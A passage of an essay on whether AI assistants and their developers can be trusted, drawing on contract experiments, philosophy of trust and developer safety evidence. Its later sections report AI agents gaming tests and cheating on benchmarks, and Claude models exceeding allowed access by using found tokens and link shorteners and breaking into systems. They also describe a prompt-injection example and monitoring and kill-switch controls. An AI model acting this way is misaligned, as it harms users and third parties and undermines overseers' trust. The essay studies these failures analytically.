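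Bartling and colleagues attribute this to differences among workers. Some repay a generous wage with hard work, while others take the money and do the minimum. A trusting employer offers high wages, finds out which workers repay them, and keeps making good offers to those workers. A distrustful employer never offers a high wage, so never learns which workers would repay it. They accept that a perfectly enforceable contract would leave no role for trust, and they tested a fourth set of rules to show that strong enough enforcement can replace it.

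This is good evidence that enforcement and trust can go together, but nothing in the three main versions forced the workers to do anything. One change made employers' promises binding, and the other let employers keep records. The experiment therefore supports checking what people have done with their freedom. It is much weaker evidence about penalties for the person you are trusting.

Research on companies has not settled whether contracts undermine trust. Lumineau (2017), in *How Contracts Influence Trust and Distrust*, notes that firms often use contracts alongside more informal ways of working together, and that researchers have long debated how contracts and trust affect each other. Some think contracts crowd out trust, while others think they help partners by spelling out who has to do what. WashU's *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships*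 presents a study by Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger as a challenge to social scientists' assumptions about contracts. However, because companies choose their own contracts, it is hard to tell from such studies whether contracts build trust or whether firms that expect a long partnership write them more carefully.

In *Contractual Effects on Trust in Interorganizational Relationships*, Imbert still finds many uncertainties in this research. Researchers first studied the effect of having a contract at all, and more recently have studied the effect of its terms. Studying the terms seems better, since the promises in Bartling's experiment bound the employer, while Malhotra and Murnighan's contract bound the person whom the other player had to trust.

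### What might carry over to AI developers

None of these studies included an AI developer, so any claim that audits and monitoring make developers more or less trustworthy is conjecture. Some of the mechanisms are still more likely than others to apply to developers.

A company's employees can feel insulted by an outside audit, even though the company itself can't. Engineers who take pride in making an assistant safe might see the audit as an accusation and stop doing anything the auditors don't require. However, the workers who resented a minimum were reacting to their own employer's decision about them. A rule that applies to every developer doesn't single anyone out, so it might cause less resentment.

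People can game controls without resenting them. The neighbour with your keys knows that the caretaker comes on Fridays and can plan around those visits. Similarly, staff who know what an audit will test can prepare the assistant for it. That would make a strict audit more like the lax one in the travel example, which most untrustworthy assistants passed. Auditors can make this harder by changing the tests and not announcing them.

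Shapiro's mechanism could also apply, since a developer that expects outside auditors to find any dangerous faults might spend less on looking for them itself. But the auditors could have the opposite effect if they ask for the results of the developer's own tests, because the developer would then have to run some.

The problem with medium enforcement applies less directly to audits. Players in the contract game could ignore their partner's honesty because they had an even chance of getting their money back, whereas an audit doesn't compensate anyone. Users might still ignore how careful a developer is if they wrongly assumed that any audited assistant must be safe. A careful developer would then attract no more customers than a careless one that had passed the same audit.

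Bartling and colleagues' results suggest that a more useful check would be a public record of how each developer dealt with past faults, including ones no rule required it to fix. This would show users what the developer does when it has a choice. Employers in the experiment could easily act on such information by making their next offer to a different worker, but someone who has spent a year giving an assistant access to her calendar, email and bank account would find it much harder to switch.

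## Can an AI system be trusted, or only relied on?

The travel user depends on her assistant and on the company that developed it. People at the company can care about her or break a promise to her, but it is much less clear that the assistant can. Some philosophers conclude that trusting an AI system is a category mistake, meaning that it applies the idea of trust to the wrong kind of thing. If they are right, the claim about safeguards needs restating, because Manzini and colleagues include both the assistant and its developer in what users may trust.

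### The category-mistake argument

In 2019, an expert group set up by the European Commission published guidelines for trustworthy AI. The group wanted the technology itself to be trustworthy, as well as the people and organisations behind it. One member, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, told an interviewer that the term "trustworthy AI" was conceptual nonsense, according to *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025).

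Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues against the guidelines. He gives five conditions for trusting someone to do something: you are confident that they will do it, you believe they are competent, you are vulnerable to what they do, they could betray you, and you expect them to act out of good will or a commitment to you. A passenger in a self-driving car can meet the first three. Ryan thinks the other two cannot be met, because an AI system feels nothing and cannot be responsible for what it does, so the passenger relies on the car but doesn't trust it.

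Ryan illustrates the point about betrayal with a story by Herman Tavani, who imagines owning a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur called Johnny-Bot. Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital, and he tells Johnny-Bot to drive through a red light, but it refuses. Tavani feels let down, though he accepts that it would be unfair to accuse Johnny-Bot of betraying him, since its programming left it no choice.

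Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, makes a similar argument about medicine. He compares a burglar who relies on a homeowner to leave at nine every Monday with a patient in pain who goes to his doctor of 15 years. Only the patient trusts the person he depends on. Hatherley thinks a patient who depends on a diagnostic system is in some ways more like the burglar. If such systems become better than doctors at diagnosis, doctors will have to defer to them, and patients may lose a relationship they value.

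Theories of trust give different reasons for thinking that AI can't be trusted. On Baier's and Jones's theories, AI lacks the good will that trust requires, because a system to which nothing matters can't be moved by the thought that someone is counting on it. On Hardin's, it lacks a motive to take your interests into account because they are yours. Hatherley quotes Hardin's remark that he would not trust "a fully programmed automaton", even one built to discover and serve his interests. Holton's theory would rule out trusting AI if it makes no sense to resent a machine, and Hawley's would if a machine can't take on commitments. Ryan and Hatherley also appeal to responsibility. If a diagnostic system misses a tumour and the patient dies, we blame the designers, the doctor or the hospital, not the system.

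Other theories of trust do not include this premise. AI meets every condition of the risk-assessment views, which Ryan calls rational accounts, but he replies that these views describe reliance rather than trust. Following O'Neill, he points out that competent people with the same evidence should agree about how reliable someone is, but may still disagree about whether to trust them. People can also trust someone with a poor record, as when they sign a peace treaty with a former enemy. Nguyen's theory, published two years after both papers, allows climbers to trust their ropes, so it can hardly exclude AI. The argument therefore persuades only people who already think that trust depends on motives or responsibility.

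At most, the "category mistake" argument shows that trusting AI is never fitting, just as it is never fitting to feel betrayed by a shelf. It doesn't show that trusting AI is impossible. Ryan says that nobody can trust AI, but he also says that people who trust it misplace their trust, which they could do only if they do trust it. Some users even form emotional bonds with chatbots that they know to be machines. Al, in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, also rejects trust in AI but warns that this line of argument faces counterarguments, including that some people do experience trust in AI and that we trust animals and institutions, which aren't human either.

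Ryan also limits his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, because he considers general AI speculative. He describes a machine's emotional reactions as programmed in advance. That description fits a fraud detector better than a current assistant, which learned from data how to respond and can do many tasks that nobody specified. The assistant may still care about nothing, but Ryan's argument would need another step to show that.

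### Trusting the people behind the system

Manzini and colleagues describe a reply by Ori Freiman, Philip Nickel and others, who say we can trust an AI system in a derived sense, by trusting the people who designed it or the experts who tested it. Ryan could accept nearly all of this, since he says eBay's customers rely on its website and algorithms but trust the company and its staff to treat them fairly. He would object only to describing this as trust in the website.

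Fei Song develops a related view in *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023), which treats an AI system as part of a network that also contains people and institutions. Song thinks we can trust the whole network if the AI is reliable and the other agents involved are trustworthy. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, object that a network can meet both conditions and still be unjust. For example, a bank with well-meaning staff and software that works as intended may still keep refusing loans to people from one neighbourhood who could repay them. Those people would be unwise to trust the network.

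Derived trust also has a more practical limit, which is that AI assistants can depart from what their developers intended. If a competent and honest company makes your kettle, you need to know little else about the kettle. But Manzini and colleagues imagine a medical assistant that gives convincing but unsafe advice because it learned from an online forum where people without medical training discuss their health. Its users could be right to trust the developer's motives and still be wrong to follow the advice. In *The Many Facets of Trust in AI*, Knowles, Richards and Kroeger (2022) likewise conclude from a literature review that trust in AI is not simply a proxy for trust in its developers, although it depends partly or wholly on how trustworthy the organisation seems. They add that people who lose trust in an algorithm may also lose trust in the organisation behind it.

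### Reliance without checking

*Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) describes a difficulty for replies that apply trust to the system itself. A theory of trust that leaves out motives can hardly explain how trustworthy AI differs from merely reliable AI, but including them seems to make trustworthy AI impossible.

Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2019), in *In AI We Trust Incrementally*, define trust by what the trustor doesn't do, so that it doesn't require the trustee to have motives. Simple trust is the willingness to rely on someone or something without "control", meaning without collecting and processing further information about their reliability. Reflective trust is the belief that the trustee has qualities that make it reasonable to rely on them without control. The fullest kind of trust combines the two. A doctor who acts on the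 output of a program that reads scans has simple trust if she is willing to do so without looking further into how well the program works. She also has reflective trust if she believes the program is accurate enough to make checking unnecessary.

*Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* develops this approach by treating trust as a measure of how efficiently a user relies on AI, given how much she monitors it. Appropriate reliance therefore always involves some trust. Under this approach, explanations of AI outputs can increase trust, as many researchers hope, but only indirectly, by making people's dealings with the system more trustworthy. The reason, as Baltes and colleagues report, is that Ferrario and Loi (2022) consider reading such explanations a form of monitoring.

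How much people check is worth measuring, and it separates cautious users from complacent ones, but it doesn't separate trust from reliance in the way Hatherley wanted. If the burglar in his example, after watching the house for a month, is willing to rely on the homeowner's routine without watching any more, he has simple trust in her. If he also thinks her habits are regular enough to justify this, he has reflective trust too. Most people who distinguish trust from reliance would say he still doesn't trust her.

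### Trust in a stated contract

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jacovi and Miller, with Ana Marasović and Yoav Goldberg, argue that people always trust AI to do something in particular, which they call the contract, and that anyone who discusses such trust should specify it. A contract might be that a system classifies scans correctly, protects privacy or doesn't discriminate by race. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep it. A person trusts the system if she thinks it is trustworthy in this sense and accepts being vulnerable to what it does.

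Stating the contract, meaning what a system is being trusted to do, can change what there is to trust. Suppose a credit-scoring model is right only half the time. A loan officer then learns from an explanation of the model that it is right much more often about one group of applicants than about others. The model's overall accuracy hasn't changed, but the officer can now reasonably trust it about that group.

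Jacovi and Miller call trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Their example is a user who trusts a model because it has an attractive interface. Well-funded teams tend to build both better interfaces and better models, so the interface is some indication of quality. But if someone secretly made the model worse, the interface would look the same and the user would trust it just as much. So the user's trust is unwarranted, even if the model is excellent. To test for this, researchers can measure how much people trust a system, make the system better or worse, and measure their trust again. The more their trust changes, the more of it is warranted.

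Asking whether a user's trust is responsive to the truth is more demanding than asking whether she has good evidence, and it helps explain why some audits are more useful than others. In the travel example, her trust would be much more responsive to the truth if she based it on the strict audit, which most untrustworthy assistants failed, than if she based it on the lax one.

As a reply to Ryan, however, the contract theory concedes much of his argument. A shelf can also keep a contract to hold a vase. Jacovi and Miller distinguish trust from reliance by whether the user attributes intentions to the machine, so one driver could trust a satnav while another merely relied on the same model. Ryan would say the first driver is making the mistake he warns against. Jacovi and Miller also say they chose the word "contract" partly because it implies an obligation on the developer, and Ryan already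 accepts that users can trust developers.

### Obligations that come from a function

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) argue that AI systems themselves have obligations. In their view, being trustworthy means being strongly disposed to fulfil your obligations, and things with functions have obligations even if they have no minds. A heart, for example, ought to pump blood. Artefacts can get functions from their designers' intentions and from a history of success. Knives have the function of cutting partly because earlier knives cut well, which benefited people and helps explain why knives still exist.

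Suppose a cancer-detection system's design prevents it from recognising the most common tumours. It does everything its designers planned, but nobody would call it trustworthy. Simion and Kelp explain this by saying that cancer-detection systems continue to exist because they find tumours, and that an obligation based on this history overrides the design. If an AI system's commitments came only from its design plan, as in one possible extension of Hawley's theory, the flawed system would be as trustworthy as a good one.

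Simion and Kelp also think that theories based on good will are too centred on humans. It seems we can tell whether a self-driving car is trustworthy without studying its psychology. Ryan would presumably say that this is a judgement about the car's reliability.

Choi, in *The Trustworthiness of AI*, denies that functions create obligations. He imagines a bioengineer creating a human being who is determined to spend her life navigating vehicles, and who survives because she is good at it. She has a function by design and by history, but she has no obligation to navigate. Choi doesn't see why the AI in a satnav would have one. Kelp and Simion reply that something with a function ought to fulfil it only when it is working normally in normal conditions, so a satnav that nobody installs in a car breaches no obligation. Their reply clarifies what the obligation would be but doesn't explain why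 there is one. In particular, it leaves open whether a heart ought to pump in the same sense that a friend ought to keep a secret.

Song raises the problem of betrayal, which was supposed to distinguish trust from reliance. Kelp and Simion question whether AI is incapable of betraying us. They suggest that we can be betrayed whenever we are entitled to expect that something ought to happen, not merely to predict that it will. A thing's function entitles us to such expectations, so on this view AI can betray us. But a shelf's function is to hold things up, so by the same reasoning the shelf that collapsed under Hawley's vase betrayed its owner, and that was supposed to be a clear case of mere reliance. Kelp and Simion add that if trust requires the possibility of betrayal and artefacts can't betray us, then people who say they trust their new car and distrust their neighbour's old one must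 be mistaken. But those people may only be using "trust" loosely.

Kelp and Simion also argue that we need a theory on which AI can be trustworthy because trusting it has benefits. AI systems diagnose some cancers much better than doctors do, and people may be unwilling to rely on systems they don't trust. These benefits are a good reason to want patients to use the systems, but, like the advantages of trusting a neighbour that Hieronymi describes, they don't bear on whether the systems deserve trust.

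Carter and Rune Nyrup raise the most serious objection for AI assistants. The function of YouTube's recommendation system is to keep people watching. If it does this perfectly by promoting conspiracy theories, it seems to count as perfectly trustworthy. Kelp and Simion accept that it is trustworthy at keeping people watching, and compare it to a trustworthy gang member who promptly carries out a murder his boss ordered. They think moral rules apply to how we use the system but don't affect how trustworthy it is.

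The travel assistant could be another such case. If its developer designed it to favour hotels that pay, and such assistants survive because those payments are profitable, then it may fulfil its function perfectly while working against the user. Manzini and colleagues would call it untrustworthy, because they require an assistant to be aligned with its user's interests and values. Their view is more useful to her here than Simion and Kelp's, since she wants to know whether the assistant serves her interests as well as whether it fulfils its function.

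### Is uncertainty enough?

Manzini and colleagues concede much of the category-mistake argument. They say that AI systems lack the psychological states, motives and commitments of full moral agents, and so cannot truly betray anyone. They still think it makes sense to speak of trusting AI, because uncertainty is essential to trust and AI systems are hard to predict. These systems are complex, opaque and partly autonomous. Our uncertainty about them comes from how they work and the complicated settings in which people use them, rather than from possible motives, as it does with people.

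But the weather is also complex and hard to predict, and Simion and Kelp use it as an example of mere reliance. When you leave home without a coat, you might rely on the temperature not to drop suddenly by 20 degrees. Hatherley's own comparison, trusting the sun to rise, doesn't test the point, because nobody doubts that it will. A forecast would make you more certain about the weather, but it would be strange to say that it reduced your need to trust the weather. Uncertainty may be necessary for trust, but it can't be what separates trust from reliance.

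Manzini and colleagues might answer that autonomy makes the difference. Unlike the weather, an assistant carries out long series of actions in pursuit of a goal. It can therefore pursue the wrong goal, and a user can sensibly ask whether it is working in her interests. Autonomy is a better basis for talking about trust than uncertainty alone, and it fits their requirement that assistants be aligned as well as competent.

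Pursuing goals doesn't settle whether an AI system can be trusted, because animals pursue goals too. People often say that they trust a dog, but Ryan thinks an owner whose dog tears up the couch can feel only disappointed. Someone who thinks we can trust dogs has some reason to think we can trust AI assistants, but someone who agrees with Ryan will need more than the pursuit of goals to think so.

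### Does training on written values change the argument?

Some developers now train an AI assistant on a written explanation of how the assistant should act and why, such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. This training might seem to supply the good will or commitment that Ryan and Hatherley found missing.

Jones's theory leaves room for trust in AI. She wrote in 1996 that we can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, natural or artificial. By artificial agents she seems to have meant firms and government bodies rather than AI, but her condition is that a trustee has a will, not that it is human. Song also allows that AI could deserve trust in future if it came to have the right kind of agency and good will.

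Jones expects a trustee to be moved by the thought that someone is counting on her, and researchers could test for something similar. They might tell the travel assistant that a user will miss her sister's wedding if a connection fails, and see whether it checks the timetable more carefully. If it did, the information would have affected its behaviour in the right way. Ryan would answer that the wedding still doesn't matter to the assistant, because nothing can matter to something without feelings. The dispute would then be about whether good will requires feeling, which no test of behaviour alone could settle.

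The assistant got its values from training, but that should not count against it. Choi's navigator got her love of navigating from an engineer. If she promised to drive you to the airport, you could still trust her to do it, and you could feel betrayed if she didn't turn up. So Hardin needs a reason other than its programming for refusing to trust a programmed automaton.

Training on values does less to answer the argument about responsibility. If an assistant tells a user that it will always point out sponsored hotels and then doesn't, it can't compensate her, and she has little reason to blame it instead of the company. But the written values give her a clearer standard for her complaint. In Jacovi and Miller's terms, they could form part of the contract if they are specific enough for someone to tell when the assistant has broken it.

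### What follows for the claim about safeguards

Whether AI can be trusted affects what it means to say that evidence of safeguards reduces the need for trust, but not whether that claim is true.

| View | What evidence of safeguards does |
|---|---|
| AI can only be relied on (Ryan, Hatherley) | Shows that the assistant is more reliable or can do less harm; any need for trust concerns the developer |
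| Derived trust (Freiman, Nickel) | Supports trust in the assistant by showing that its makers and testers are competent and honest |
| Reliance without checking (Ferrario and colleagues) | Gives users a reason to check less, and so to trust more |
| Trust in a contract (Jacovi and Miller) | Supports trust in the stated contract, if a worse assistant would have produced worse evidence |
| Obligations from functions (Simion and Kelp) | Shows whether the assistant fulfils its function, which may not be the one users have in mind |
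| Trust under uncertainty (Manzini and colleagues) | Makes users more certain about the assistant, and so reduces their need to trust it |

Ferrario and colleagues' view comes closest to reversing the claim that safeguards reduce the need to trust AI. Most users can't inspect an assistant, so they have to rely on it without control, whether or not anyone else has tested it. Learning that independent experts have tested it makes that reliance more reasonable, but the users still aren't checking the assistant themselves.

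On Ryan's view, the claim still holds, but it becomes two claims, one about relying on the assistant and one about trusting its developer. Suppose outside testers show that payments from hotels have no effect on the travel assistant's choices. The user has learned that the assistant is reliable in this respect, much as she might learn from an inspection certificate that a lift is safe. She also has less need to take the developer's word about payments. But she still has to trust the developer not to change the assistant after the test, and to fix anything the testers missed.

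In *Before and beyond trust*, Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues (2022) argue that trying to increase public trust in medical AI is at best ineffective and can be dangerous, because trust can leave people exposed. They prefer reliance backed by strong laws and regulation, from which deserved trust might later grow.

This approach requires that someone can be held responsible when an assistant fails. Andreas Matthias argued that it can be unfair to blame the makers of machines that learn, because nobody has enough control over what such machines do. If he is right and AI can't be responsible either, the user may have nobody to hold responsible. Ryan replies that it would be absurd for a carmaker to deny responsibility for a crash on the grounds that its car made the decision. He also fears that calling the car trustworthy would make this excuse easier to accept.

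## What evidence of trustworthiness can an AI developer give its users?

Even someone who thinks we can only rely on AI, never trust it, has to decide how far to rely on a particular assistant and whether to trust its developer. Manzini and colleagues organise the evidence that could help by the target of trust (the assistant or its developer) and by what users expect of each (competence, and alignment with users' interests and values).

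### Four ways to fail a user

Any of the four combinations can go wrong. The table gives one failure of each kind for the travel assistant.

| | Competence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | It books a connection that nobody could make, and describes the trip so convincingly that the user doesn't check | It gets a cheap room by working around a members-only restriction, which neither the user nor the developer wanted |
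| Developer | It means well, but its weak security lets thieves copy users' passport details | It designs the assistant to favour hotels that have paid for placement |

Evidence about one kind of failure may be useless for judging others. For example, an assistant designed to favour paying hotels over non-paying ones would pass a test of whether it follows its developer's instructions.

Manzini and colleagues think trust in an assistant is connected to trust in its developer. They argue that an assistant can be trustworthy only if its developer has the skill to make it capable, and both the skill and the motives to align it with users. This seems slightly too strong, because a careless developer could release a well-behaved assistant by luck. But users would then have no reason to expect the next version to behave well, so anyone who plans to keep using an assistant needs evidence about the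 developer too.

In 2024, Manzini and colleagues called their approach speculative because highly capable assistants that could act for users in many areas of life did not yet exist. Such assistants are now in wide use, so there are records of what they have done.

### Evidence at three levels

Manzini and colleagues want evidence at three levels, starting with the assistant's design. Developers can show that they tested the assistant during development, monitored its behaviour after release and studied how people respond to it. For instance, a friendly AI tutor may make a child keener to practise calculus, but its developer should check that the child doesn't form false beliefs about what the tutor can do.

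Evidence about design leaves gaps, partly because nobody can foresee every situation an assistant will meet. For example, two assistants might compete for the same concert tickets, and one might force the other to settle for something worse. Testing an assistant also doesn't show what the company will do with the personal information it collects. The second level of evidence is therefore the developer's own practices, such as published principles, internal review bodies, risk management plans, and testing teams that work independently of the people building the assistant.

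The third level is governance by outsiders, including regulators, auditors and standards bodies. Manzini and colleagues think users need it because developers' commercial aims can conflict with users' interests and because developers have legitimate reasons to keep some information secret.

### Claims that someone could show to be false

Manzini and colleagues draw on an earlier report, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), for the form that a developer's evidence should take. The report, written by a large group of researchers from universities, institutes and AI companies, responded to the many ethics principles that AI companies had published. These principles didn't bind the companies, and outsiders could rarely tell whether a company was following its own. Brundage, Avin and colleagues point out that air passengers trust an aircraft manufacturer because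 of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions that make flying safe, rather than its publicity about safety.

Brundage and colleagues recommend verifiable claims, which they define as falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and arguments. This standard is looser than formal verification, in which computer scientists prove mathematically that a system has some property. Most claims about AI systems can only be shown to be likely or unlikely.

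Suppose the developer of the travel assistant promises that it "always puts travellers first". It is hard to imagine an observation that would clearly refute this. The developer could instead say:

*In the version released on 1 June, a hotel's payments to us don't affect whether the assistant recommends it. We ran 10,000 pairs of requests that differed only in whether a particular hotel was paying us, and the assistant recommended the hotel equally often in both cases, to within half a percentage point.*

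Anyone with access to that version and its settings could repeat the test and might find a larger difference. The new claim also covers much less than the old one, leaving out airlines, hotels that the developer owns, and the version released in July. A developer can choose which promises to make precise, so users also have reason to notice which ones it has left vague.

A developer can make claims that could be checked but that no one has checked. Brundage and colleagues recommend ten ways to make checking easier, including third-party audits, rewards for people who find safety flaws, and public funding for computing power so that academics can test companies' claims. They accept that verifiable claims are not enough for trustworthy development, which also depends on a developer's values, how it treats the people its systems affect, and the law.

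*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* uses the word "trust" in a surprising way, given how Manzini and colleagues use the report. In it, to trust a developer is to gain confidence in its claims because of evidence that they are accurate, and a developer earns trust by providing that evidence. So verifiable claims create trust in the 2020 report but largely replace it in the 2024 paper. The two can be compatible on what the evidence does for users, but the older report's use of "trust" is closer to Affleck and colleagues' than to Graham's.

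### Commitments

Many developers publish principles for their own conduct or their models' conduct. One of the most detailed examples is the constitution Anthropic uses in training its Claude models. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* treats such statements of values as high-level claims, which outsiders can use to judge what an organisation later does.

Commitments are weak evidence of trustworthiness, because an untrustworthy developer could easily copy them. Manzini and colleagues note that making commitments can improve a company's reputation immediately, while breaking them often has few consequences. A long, specific commitment is somewhat harder to fake than a slogan, because it gives critics more chances to catch the developer breaking it.

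A published principle mainly describes the alignment that the developer says it is aiming for. It does not show that the developer can train an assistant to act that way. On Hawley's theory, commitments matter more because they make it appropriate to trust or distrust the developer, but users still need other evidence to decide between the two.

### Procedures and safety cases

Developers also describe what they do to prevent harm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out protections for each stage of a model's life. During research, OpenAI runs models in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. When staff start using a model, the company tests its alignment and monitors it closely. After release, it adds larger-scale protections against misuse and misalignment. The company calls this "defense in depth", meaning that each layer may catch what another misses.

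A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough. Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power already prepare safety cases. An AI developer might argue that a model cannot reach the internet during training, describe its own attempts to break out of the sandbox, and explain why those attempts would have found any serious gap. A critic could then look for the weakest step in the argument. With only a list of protections, it is much harder to tell what would have to go wrong for them to fail.

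OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes that developers have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to be as rigorous about AI as about aircraft. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the proposed measures include tamper-proof records of what AI agents do and live monitoring that can pause a training run. The measures apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of a finished model, so even a perfect safety case of this kind would give the travel user little information about whether her assistant books well.

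Some procedures only limit the harm a failure can do. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* describes a system called Control Room. Whenever a research job at OpenAI requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission. If someone withdraws permission, the job stops getting output within 35 seconds, though it can keep running. Control Room doesn't make a model more competent or better aligned, and a person or a monitoring system has to detect a problem and tell it to cut off the job's access. It works like the spending cap, except that it mainly protects people outside the company from its experiments. CIOL notes that OpenAI hasn't released independent test results for the system or said how often it has used it.

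Describing such a system takes far less money and skill than building one, and it can be difficult for outsiders to tell whether a developer has built what it describes. Laws that require developers to describe their procedures accurately could make false descriptions riskier. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices fit a California law on AI transparency and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. But users learn less about a developer's motives from a document the law requires than from one the developer chose to publish.

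Outsiders sometimes grade these practices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, partly for its transparency and its relatively well-established safety framework, and gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Such grades save users from reading the documents. However, if graders reward transparency, a developer can improve its grade by publishing more, even if its assistant gets no safer.

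### Test results

Developers usually release a model with a system card, a document describing the model and the tests they ran on it. OpenAI reports in the card for GPT-6 Astra that the model is much less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to take harmful actions such as making unauthorised transactions, losing data or getting around controls. This is more direct evidence about the travel assistant than any commitment could be. A user would also want to know the actual rate of harmful actions, since a model can be much safer than its predecessor and still not safe enough to have her credit card.

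An untrustworthy developer could choose easy tests or leave out bad results, but inventing exact figures is risky because someone may try to reproduce them. Exact figures can also be honest mistakes. In September 2025, Anthropic (2025) corrected its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which had given the wrong numbers for a test involving impossible coding tasks. It had published the right numbers a month earlier in a document about a later model. Until the correction, anyone relying on the card had false information, though the developer may have been sincere. The correction, which a vaguer claim would never have needed, is some evidence that the developer checks its work.

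Most public data on model safety comes from developers' own tests, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The AI safety startup Gray Swan launched the tracker, called the Frontier Hazard Tracker, in December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat, for example by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8 percent. The rate was 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

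Even the lowest of these rates may matter. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents have many chances to cheat every day in ordinary work. With 250 chances like those in the test, an agent would cheat about twice at a rate of 0.8 percent, ten times at 4.1 percent and 157 times at 62.8 percent. Everyday tasks may tempt agents less often than scenarios designed to tempt them, so these numbers illustrate the scale of the problem but don't predict what any user will see.

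Cheating is mostly a failure of alignment, because an agent that cheats may be capable of doing the work. Another Gray Swan benchmark, which tests resistance to prompt injection, is more about competence. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an assistant reads, such as invisible text on a hotel's web page telling the assistant to book the most expensive suite. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. Attackers who had up to 15 attempts succeeded against it 2.3 percent of the time, compared with 94.3 percent for an open model from Nvidia. But another Google model was among the worst cheats, so a user who judged either model by the company's name could be badly wrong.

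Results also depend on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes CheatBench, a cheating benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Among the models the article names, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, at 11 percent, compared with its 4.1 percent on Gray Swan's test. Grok was at 78 percent on CheatBench and Gemini at 75. The two tests give fairly similar results about which models cheat a lot, so a user could put some weight on the ranking, but neither figure for Claude Opus 5.5 is a general measure of how often it cheats. One of the researchers behind CheatBench also says that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep cheating under control, so the rate depends partly on the user's instructions.

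An untrustworthy developer can write a good policy more easily than it can produce a good result on someone else's test. The easiest way to do well on the test may be to make a model that actually cheats less. But developers can prepare a model for a test, as they can prepare for an audit, and the model might still cheat just as much elsewhere. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) applies a similar standard to the signs of trustworthiness that users see, and asks designers to look for "expensive" cues, which are hard to fake.

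### Disclosed failures

Developers sometimes publish evidence that makes their assistants look worse. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude models exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, reaching data behind a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on a web tool.

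Some of these failures look like incompetence and others like misalignment. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final step of a form, but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. Claude Mythos 5, by contrast, found that a state agency's public dashboard gave every visitor an access token, and used one to query a database without paying. It was able to get the data but ignored a limit on how it should do so.

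When Anthropic reports that Claude sometimes works around restrictions, a reader may trust Claude less and Anthropic more. She has reason to give Claude less freedom and to worry about what it will do when a website blocks it. But she also has less reason to suspect Anthropic of concealing failures, since a developer that cared only about its image would rather hide embarrassing findings.

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The police say Anthropic, the model's developer, discovered the tip on 28 September, and they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Disclosing the tip was a sign of honesty, but the delay suggests that the company's monitoring was not very good.

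An untrustworthy developer could also disclose minor failures to seem candid while hiding serious ones. Anthropic considers the October cases much less serious than others it disclosed earlier in the year, and says they had minimal real-world impact. It withheld the names of most of the organisations and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is a good reason, but the missing information makes it harder for readers to check the company's judgement.

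Even an honest developer can disclose only the problems it finds. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in July. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, an outside evaluator, it noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident in it. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious.

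The first report may have been entirely sincere, but it was incomplete. Ranking developers by how few failures they disclose would therefore be a mistake. A developer with a short list may have a safe assistant, may have searched badly, or may have kept quiet about failures it found. To interpret the list, a user needs to know how thoroughly the developer looked.

### From tests to new situations

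Users want to know how an assistant will handle their own requests, most of which nobody has tested. Statistics can help if the tests resemble those requests. Suppose the travel assistant makes 300 test bookings and none goes wrong. An assistant that failed 1 percent of the time would have only about a 5 percent chance of making 300 bookings without a failure (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), so the travel assistant's true failure rate is probably below 1 percent. But it could easily be 0.3 percent, which would mean about 3,000 failures in a million bookings.

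This reasoning fails if the test bookings differ from real ones in ways that matter. Many of the failures Anthropic disclosed in October began with unclear or impossible tasks. A test made up of clear, possible bookings would show little about what an assistant does when the hotel is full and its user insists on a room.

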